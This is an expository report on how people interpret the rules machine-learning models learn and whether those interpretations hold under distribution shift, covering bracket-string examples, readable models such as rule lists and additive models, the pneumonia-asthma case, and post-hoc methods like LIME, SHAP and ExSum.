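# Human understanding of the rules AI systems learn, and its reliability when inputs change

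## Why the same behaviour can follow from different rules

The developers of a machine-learning model choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then changes these numbers until the model's outputs match a large set of examples. The result is a learned rule, which is the mapping or procedure the trained model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Programmers write the rules for most software, but no one writes a learned rule, and in a large neural network (a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units) no one can work it out just by reading the parameters. An interpretation is a person's or tool's statement of what rule the model follows. The evaluator is whoever forms or checks that statement, and may be a layperson, a domain expert such as a doctor, or a researcher.

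Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training examples. Inputs from that source are in-distribution. In use, a model may also receive inputs from a different source, which are out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They then tested it on other slides from that hospital and on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. They measured the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen metastatic patch higher than a randomly chosen non-metastatic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.98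 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this mild drop as a sign that the network had picked up regularities that carry over. We cannot tell from the two scores which regularities those were, or how the network would do at a third hospital.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, where the proportions of the answers change (for example, a disease becomes more common), and concept shift, where the relation between input and right answer changes. Covariate shift matters most here because it can expose an existing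 difference between rules.

### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, state two rules that a network might learn for sorting strings of brackets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In what follows, o(j) is the number of opening brackets among the first j characters, c(j) is the number of closing brackets among them, and n is the length of the string.

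The equal-count rule accepts a string if o(n) = c(n), so only the totals matter. The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j. This means that closing brackets never outnumber opening brackets at any point in the string, so each closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to pair with.

| String | Openings so far | Closings so far | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
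| `(())` | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | accepts | accepts |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| `())(` | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | accepts | rejects |

The last string has two openings and two closings, but its first three characters contain two closings and only one opening, so the nesting rule rejects it. The equal-count rule accepts it because order doesn't affect the totals.

If the training data contain only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree, a network with either rule gets every training example right, and every held-out example of the same kind. The strings missing from such data are not rare. Of the sixteen bracket strings of length four, both rules reject the ten with unequal totals and accept the two that are properly nested, but they disagree on the other four. Among strings with m openings and m closings, only one in m + 1 is properly nested, so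 the rules disagree on a larger share of these strings as length increases. At twenty characters, they disagree on ten out of every eleven strings with equal totals. The networks that Li and colleagues trained on such data did not all learn the same rule.

### Why more data of the same kind does not settle it

Learning theory offers guarantees about new inputs, and it is worth seeing why they do not help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out a standard one. Take a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n independent training examples, and let k be the length of that rule in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

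error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples will therefore, with 99 percent probability, err on fewer than 1 percent of new inputs from the source that supplied the examples. If that source never produces `())(`, the network's response to `())(` doesn't affect this error rate, so the guarantee can hold for both bracket rules. A million more examples from the same source would tighten the bound but would not help us choose between the rules.

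The preference for short rules can even lead a learner to the wrong one. Yang and colleagues imagine a learner that sees every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long. The intended rule accepts a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify at these lengths, so a rule that lists those two strings is right on all the training data, but it wrongly rejects 000111. With so few training strings, the list may well be shorter to write down than the general rule. Yang and colleagues call a whole rule a shortcut if it matches the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. The word usually refers to a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

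A model can learn a shortcut for two different reasons, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) separate in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the shortcut improves the model's score on the training data. They cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In other cases many rules score equally well, and arbitrary details of the training procedure decide which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that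 fixes a model's starting parameters. The copies of each model scored about the same on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. The bracket strings are a pure case of underspecification, since both rules score equally well on familiar data.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a transformation from a few worked pairs and apply it to a new grid. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one puzzle where an arithmetic rule and a rival rule give identical results on all five worked pairs, but the arithmetic rule overshoots by one cell on the test grid. Checking the rules against the five pairs could not have revealed this error, so a solver needs some prior sense of which kind of rule is more natural.

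### Ways to test an interpretation

An evaluator might believe that a network follows the equal-count rule when it actually follows the nesting rule. Several tests might catch the mistake, depending on the inputs.

Forward and counterfactual simulation both measure simulatability, which is how well an evaluator can predict a model's outputs. Both go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, the evaluator receives an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the evaluator starts from a known input and output and reasons about a change. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In Hase and Bansal's version, from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenter changes the input and the evaluator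 predicts the new output. The rest of this report uses "counterfactual simulation" in Hase and Bansal's sense.

A good score shows that the evaluator can anticipate the model on inputs like those tested, but not why. If the model is usually right, an evaluator who knows nothing about it but can do the task will also predict it well. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that evaluators could not predict well just by giving the true answer. They also measured how well people did before seeing any explanations, kept the explained examples apart from the test items, and required a prediction on every item. Some researchers now replace the person with a simulator, a language model that predicts another model's outputs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) score a simulator with and without the explanation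 and use the difference to measure how much the explanation helps. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but an explanation that helps a simulator may not help a person.

The mistaken evaluator predicts every output correctly in forward simulation on familiar bracket strings. Counterfactual simulation may not reveal the error either. Reversing one bracket in an accepted string always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so both rules reject the result and the evaluator's prediction is again correct. A different edit, such as swapping the second and fourth brackets of `(())`, reveals the error because the two rules give different answers for the resulting string, `())(`.

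It is harder for the evaluator to spot the model's errors, which requires knowing both what the model does and what it should have done. A person can know one without the other. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, report an experiment on apartment prices in which people were best at predicting the output of a simple, transparent model, but transparency made them worse at noticing its large mistakes. Spotting errors is close to what matters in practice, but on familiar bracket strings a network with either rule makes no errors to spot.

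Fidelity needs no human judgement at all. It is the share of inputs on which a description and the model give the same output. Often the description is a surrogate, a simpler model that someone has fitted to imitate the complex one so that people can read it. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the formula for classification:

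F = (1/n) Σ 1(model's output on input i = surrogate's output on input i),

where 1(·) counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not. The number always belongs to a particular set of inputs. As a description of a network that follows the nesting rule, the equal-count rule has a fidelity of 100 percent on the familiar strings, 75 percent on all sixteen strings of length four, and zero on strings with equal totals in the wrong order. High fidelity can also miss the very thing that makes a network good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the real data less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model that had learned from the data directly.

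In ablation, a researcher disables part of the network and observes what changes. If the output changes, that part made a difference on that input, which is a kind of causal evidence that the other tests do not supply. If nothing changes, the researcher learns less, because other parts may have compensated or the chosen inputs may never have depended on that part. Suppose one component compares the totals and another checks the order. The totals alone determine the right answer on familiar strings, so disabling the order component could leave accuracy unchanged, and the researcher might well conclude that it does nothing. Li and colleagues found that the effects of ablation on familiar strings were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones.

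### Fidelity and faithfulness

Testing on unfamiliar inputs is enough to tell the two bracket rules apart, since they disagree on `())(`. But it can't always show how a network applies a rule. One way to apply the nesting rule is to keep a count that goes up for each opening bracket and down for each closing one, and reject the string if the count ever drops below zero or doesn't end at zero. Another is to repeatedly delete every adjacent pair `()` and accept the string if nothing remains. The two procedures agree on every string. If a network uses the counter, an explanation based on deletion therefore has perfect fidelity to its outputs but is wrong about how it produces them.

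The deletion story lacks faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and they deny that a user's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words and would make better decisions, although by construction the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider strict faithfulness unrealistic, because an interpretation simplifies the model, which loses information and must make it wrong somewhere.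 They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an interpretation is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

There is some evidence of the same gap in language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how closely each pair agreed in their leaning towards yes or no, and in the effect of deleting each sentence of the prompt. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the agreement on answers arose when both models had learned the same fact. It shrank once the study accounted for the correct answer, and reversed on questions that both models got right. Even so, matching answers are plainly a poor guide to whether two models rely on the same parts of the text.

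### Five views and four disputes

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by arguing that people should use models whose rules they can read, at least for important decisions. Others accept an opaque model and explain it after training, for instance with a surrogate model or with scores showing which features most influenced the output. A third group looks for the mechanism, the internal variables and steps that cause the model's output. Li and colleagues would judge an interpretation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the internal pattern behind the prediction does not cause that behaviour. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust requires only the freedom to run a model at will and study its behaviour. If so, trust depends largely on testing the model with shifted inputs.

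The evidence bears on four questions that researchers disagree about. The first is how well people who have been shown a rule can apply it to unusual inputs, where the model may go wrong. The second is whether people can find a rule that nobody told them to look for. The third is whether a simplified description of a model that is accurate on the data used to build the description stays accurate on other data. The fourth and newest is whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested with both people and simulators.

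## The view that models should have rules people can read

If a learned rule is short enough to read, people don't have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Someone who can read the nesting rule can work out the answer for `())(` even if no such string appeared in the training data.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of models with rules people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use them for decisions that can seriously harm people, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. In a readable model, the rules people read are the procedure that produces the output, so they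 describe the model exactly on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Rudin describes a readable model as one whose designers restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject, but gives no all-purpose definition. For example, designers may require that a predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises. For tables of data, they often limit the model's size, since people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

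### Rule lists, decision sets and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin's example comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which learned it from criminal records in Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
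3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply the list to any person, including someone whose combination of traits was rare in the records. The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with three. A reader who finds that odd can see which lines to dispute.

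CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the list does about as well on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A simpler model also reduces clerical mistakes because staff have less to enter. If they mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-item forms will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

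The rules in a decision set apply independently, so their order doesn't matter. This can make a single rule easier to interpret than one far down a rule list, which applies only to cases that every earlier rule missed. (Order doesn't matter in the Florida list either, because its three conditions all lead to the same prediction.) *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. However, two rules in a set can apply to the same case and give different predictions, so designers try to limit the overlap.

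A generalized additive model works more like a points system. It gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the general form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability p that a patient dies, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve of any shape that turns the value of feature j into a score, and people can view it as a graph. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the scores can be added. For a probability, this is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a total score s corresponds to p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Caruana and colleagues also add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

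Their model of death from pneumonia supplies approximate numbers for an example. Suppose a patient is 86 years old with a temperature above 41.5°C, and all other terms are zero:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 |

The baseline alone corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death, and the total of −0.85 corresponds to about 30 percent. For a patient under 50 without a fever, the age score is −0.27 and the risk is about 8 percent. Counterfactual simulation is easy with such a model because changing one feature changes only the terms that contain it.

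### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, while logistic regression (an additive model in which each input has a straight-line effect) scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

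The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records showed each patient's risk after treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know the risk before deciding on treatment. A hospital relying on a model that had learned this pattern would have classed asthmatic patients as low-risk and sent them home without the care that had kept them alive.

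Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed the danger, because they had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Like the surgeons' ink marks in the skin cancer example, the asthma pattern improved the model's score. It would have failed only once people acted on the model's predictions and so changed the relation between asthma and death, a concept shift caused by the model itself.

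The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the number responsible and change it.

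Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 single-feature terms and 10 terms for pairs of features on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It scored 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods built from many decision trees (0.849 and 0.846). They did not train a new neural network for comparison, but the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s.

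The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can correct this by setting the term to zero or redrawing the graph. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause for both patterns, which the original project had missed. These two findings are better evidence for readable models than the asthma term, because the researchers already knew to look for asthma.

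The graphs also revealed gaps in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91 percent of patients, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covers that range, so a reader can see how the model would treat a heart rate of 80, but no data support that part of the curve.

Readers had to know that asthma is dangerous to spot the asthma problem. Other features are harder to judge. The predicted risk jumps at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat older patients differently or the jump is an accident of training. They warn that the graphs show correlations and could change if someone added or removed other features. They also did not report a trial of the repaired model, so the case for the repair is based on medical knowledge rather than measured outcomes.

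### How much complexity people can handle

Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method, scoring 0.7833 against 0.7835, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They explain it by showing the six largest terms for each of three patients, which helps readers understand individual predictions but shows only a small part of the whole rule.

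Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity make decision sets harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and showed them rules about the meals or medicines that suited imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help. Some questions asked for a suitable output, which is forward simulation. Others asked people to check a suggested output, or to judge whether replacing one feature would change whether the suggestion was right. Separate experiments varied three things:

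- the size of the set, from two to ten lines, with two or five items in each output
- the number of new concepts, from one to five, where a concept is a combination of conditions that the rules either name or write out in full
- the number of times the relevant features appeared, from two to five

New concepts slowed people down most, adding around 20 seconds to the time for a correct answer. Longer rules added around 10 seconds, though the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repetition added a few seconds at most, which was not significant. To the researchers' surprise, people took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out.

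None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. That is encouraging, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. They also excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing practice questions, which left 367. The results therefore describe people who are comfortable with logic and have at most ten lines to read. Following a rule is also different from noticing its mistakes, as the apartment-price experiment showed.

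Designers often keep rules short because they assume people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this with 158 pairs of learned rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair generally had a shorter and a longer rule of similar quality, and participants chose the one they found more plausible. Across 1,002 judgements, participants showed no preference for short rules in any domain. They preferred longer rules for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference, where 0 means no relation) and for cities (0.20).

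People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, and if people read a rule this way, adding a condition seems to make it cover more. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had passed questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

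In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Their preferences followed the success rate but not the number of films. In one pair, a rule was right for 52 percent of 995 films and a longer rule for 53 percent of 55 films. The second figure's margin of error is about four times as wide, so it predicts the rule's success on new films much less reliably. People who choose between rules by how convincing they seem may well choose ones based on too little data.

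### Many accurate models with different rules

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well and an additive one won a prize. Rudin suggests that governments could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

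To explain why accurate readable models should be common, Rudin appeals to the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same murder. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as all the models of a given type whose training error is below a threshold. If L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error any model of that type achieves, and θ is the extra error we are willing to accept, the set contains every f for which

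L(f) ≤ L* + θ.

Limited data often can't single out one best model, so many models may perform about equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. But *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges that it is generally difficult to prove such a model exists for a particular problem, and that finding one directly can be even harder.

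But underspecification affects readable models too. If several models fit the data equally well, reading one doesn't show that its rule is the right one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with raising this problem when he asked which of the well-fitting models we should interpret. For example, a developer who wanted the nesting rule for brackets could train a readable model and get the equal-count rule instead. The developer could understand that rule completely, but the model would still wrongly accept `())(`.

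Rudin replies that having many good models is not necessarily bad, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), for which she is the corresponding author, adds that equally accurate models can differ in fairness, complexity and the features they rely on, and that the usual practice of training just one hides these options. In the statistics blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse*, Jessica quotes a co-blogger's stronger claim that experts may easily see which models are less likely to work on new data.

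This reply is convincing when the experts know something the data do not show. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, and anyone who knows what brackets are for would choose the nesting rule. The reply is weaker when nobody has such knowledge, as with the jump in risk at age 86. The blog post includes no experiment showing that experts choose well, and the film experiment gives some reason for doubt, although its participants were not experts.

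The argument about accuracy is also weaker outside tables of data. For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a particular bird. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. People can see which parts it compares, but its measure of similarity is learned and hard to read. For language, no rule list or additive model comes close to matching large language models.

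### Accuracy under distribution shift

Readable rules can still fail on new kinds of input, and few studies have compared how readable and opaque models perform there. The most direct recent comparison is *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which tested an additive model with pairwise terms against LightGBM, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. For each dataset, the researchers removed a region of inputs, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. They used a search algorithm to find regions that were especially hard to predict from the remaining data.

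R² is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and less than 0 for anything worse. Over 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell by an average of 0.247 less than LightGBM's (95 percent confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488), and it fell less on 18 of the 22. But two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage, and the median difference is only about 0.12.

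The choice of datasets matters even more. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out datasets on which both models had an R² below zero in the missing region. On two of these, the additive model's R² was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6. Including just those two would make the average heavily favor LightGBM. The additive model seems to have usually lost a little less accuracy than LightGBM, but it sometimes failed far more badly.

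Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the advantage to smooth curves that each depend on only one or two features. An opaque model could be smooth too, so the result may have little to do with readability. The study also covered only covariate shift, not a concept shift like the one in the pneumonia case.

Newer opaque models can also lose accuracy when inputs change. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine large models pretrained on many tables of data. All nine lost accuracy on three datasets with real-world shifts. The models whose training included real tables did better on the shifted data, but only because they were also more accurate on the unshifted data. They lost about as much accuracy as the others.

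## The view that an opaque model can be explained after training

The most accurate models for text and images are usually ones that nobody can read. Developers who want that accuracy often train an opaque model and then use a separate method to explain it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which criticizes this approach, calls it the dominant one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that developers should choose a model for its accuracy and choose the explanation separately. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, a model must handle a huge vocabulary and words that change each other's meaning, which no short list of rules can do. Their methods need only the model's outputs, so they work for any model. A developer can compare two very different models on the same terms, or replace one without teaching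 users a new kind of explanation. Different users can also get explanations of different lengths. They mention one case where 41 rules were overwhelming and another where a user patiently analysed 29,050.

They accept that a readable model is better if it is just as accurate, or if law or ethics requires an exact explanation. So their dispute with Rudin is mostly about how often a readable model is accurate enough, and whether an approximate explanation is worth having when it isn't.

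The best evidence for this view is a case where explanations exposed a shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a classifier learned to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in old internet discussion groups. It was right on 94.0 percent of held-out messages, but the explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. Another version, trained on data without many of these words, scored lower on held-out messages (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 percent). People who saw the explanations usually picked this second version, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant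 picking the first.

### How LIME explains one prediction

The method behind those explanations is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single input, in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a sentence or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
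3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few words or patches and counting errors on heavily weighted copies most.

If f(z) is the model's output on copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's and π(z) is the weight, the last step minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

This example uses the sentence "This is not bad" and made-up numbers for a model's probability that the sentence is positive. For simplicity, only "not" and "bad" can be deleted.

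| Copy | Model's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| This is not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting surrogate starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and adds 0.2 if "bad" is present. The score for "bad" is positive because deleting "bad" from the full sentence lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.4. The score is misleading for other sentences. Adding "bad" to "This is" lowers the model's output from 0.6 to 0.1 but raises the surrogate's output. A linear surrogate cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad", so it is accurate only close to the original sentence.

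Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words each prediction used. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words. They also note that LIME must fail on a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone is a property of the whole image and no set of patches can explain it.

### What a Shapley value measures

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score features with a formula from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In their method, called SHAP, the members are the features and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline, the output to expect when no feature is known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is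 its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. In a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

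Suppose a deleted word counts as unknown. Revealing "not" before "bad" changes the output from 0.6 to 0.4, and revealing it after "bad" changes the output from 0.1 to 0.9. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, −0.2 and +0.8, which is +0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.5 and +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. LIME gives "bad" a score of +0.2 from the same four outputs. Both scores are calculated correctly. They differ because LIME gives more weight to copies close to the full sentence, where "bad" raises the output, while the Shapley value weights both orders equally.

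Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley value because its scores have three properties. The scores and the baseline add up to the model's exact output (here 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9, while LIME's add up to 0.8). A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its score never falls. They prove that no other additive scores have all three properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has chosen v, which defines what it means not to know a feature. Different choices of v can give very different scores.

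### From single explanations to general rules

We cannot infer a model's rule from the score for one word in one sentence. One remedy is to show people a few well-chosen explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues rate a feature as important if it has high scores across many inputs, then repeatedly pick the example that adds the most important features not yet shown. People must still work out the general pattern themselves.

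Other methods produce the rules directly. Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, first run LIME on many inputs to collect conditions that matter, such as "the mushroom has no odour". A search algorithm then combines the conditions into rules such as "if the mushroom has no odour, the model predicts that it is edible". The algorithm favours rules that carry information about the model's output, because a rule can have a high success rate without showing how the model decides. For example, if a model gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, a rule that predicts this answer for a random half of the cases will be right 80 percent of the time.

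A marketing platform uses this method to produce daily reports on its models. For one financial company, the reports average about 300 rules, which match the model on 71 percent of cases. Marketers check the rules for patterns that break the law or contradict experts, and switch the model off if they find any. This check is useful, but the rules fail to match the model on the other 29 percent of cases, so a bad pattern could easily be missing from the report.

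Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, set out a way to test the general conclusions that people draw from single explanations. They studied a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, which suggests that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of credit. ExSum turns this hunch into a precise rule, that every word at least as positive as "memorable" scores between 0.48 and 1. It then measures three things:

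- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness measures how narrow the range is, as the chance that a randomly chosen word's score falls outside it.

| Range for positive words | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

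The hunch was wrong for almost every word it covered. If a range is wide enough to hold 90 percent of the time, we learn little more from it than that positive words rarely count against a review.

Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. On new sentences from the same source, the rules had a validity of 89.4 percent and a sharpness of 26.2 percent. A random score would satisfy rules with ranges that wide about 74 percent of the time, so the rules did only about 15 percentage points better than chance. ExSum also tests only whether people have generalised correctly from the SHAP scores, not whether the scores are faithful to the model.

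### Fitting an explanation to the worst case

A surrogate explanation that matches a model on familiar data may rely on different features. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always rise and fall together. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always match, even though the explanation uses a feature the model ignores. If the features become independent, and each is positive half the time, the outputs match only 50 percent of the time.

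Their solution is to choose the explanation that does best under the shift that is worst for it:

Ê = argmin over E of [ max over δ in Δ of 𝔼 ℓ(E(x), B(x)) ], with x drawn from p_δ.

Here B is the opaque model, E is a candidate explanation and ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between them. Δ is a set of possible shifts, and p_δ is the familiar data after shift δ. For each candidate, the method finds the shift in Δ that causes the most disagreement with the model, then picks the candidate for which this disagreement is smallest. It doesn't require the right answers for the shifted data, because it only compares the explanation with the model.

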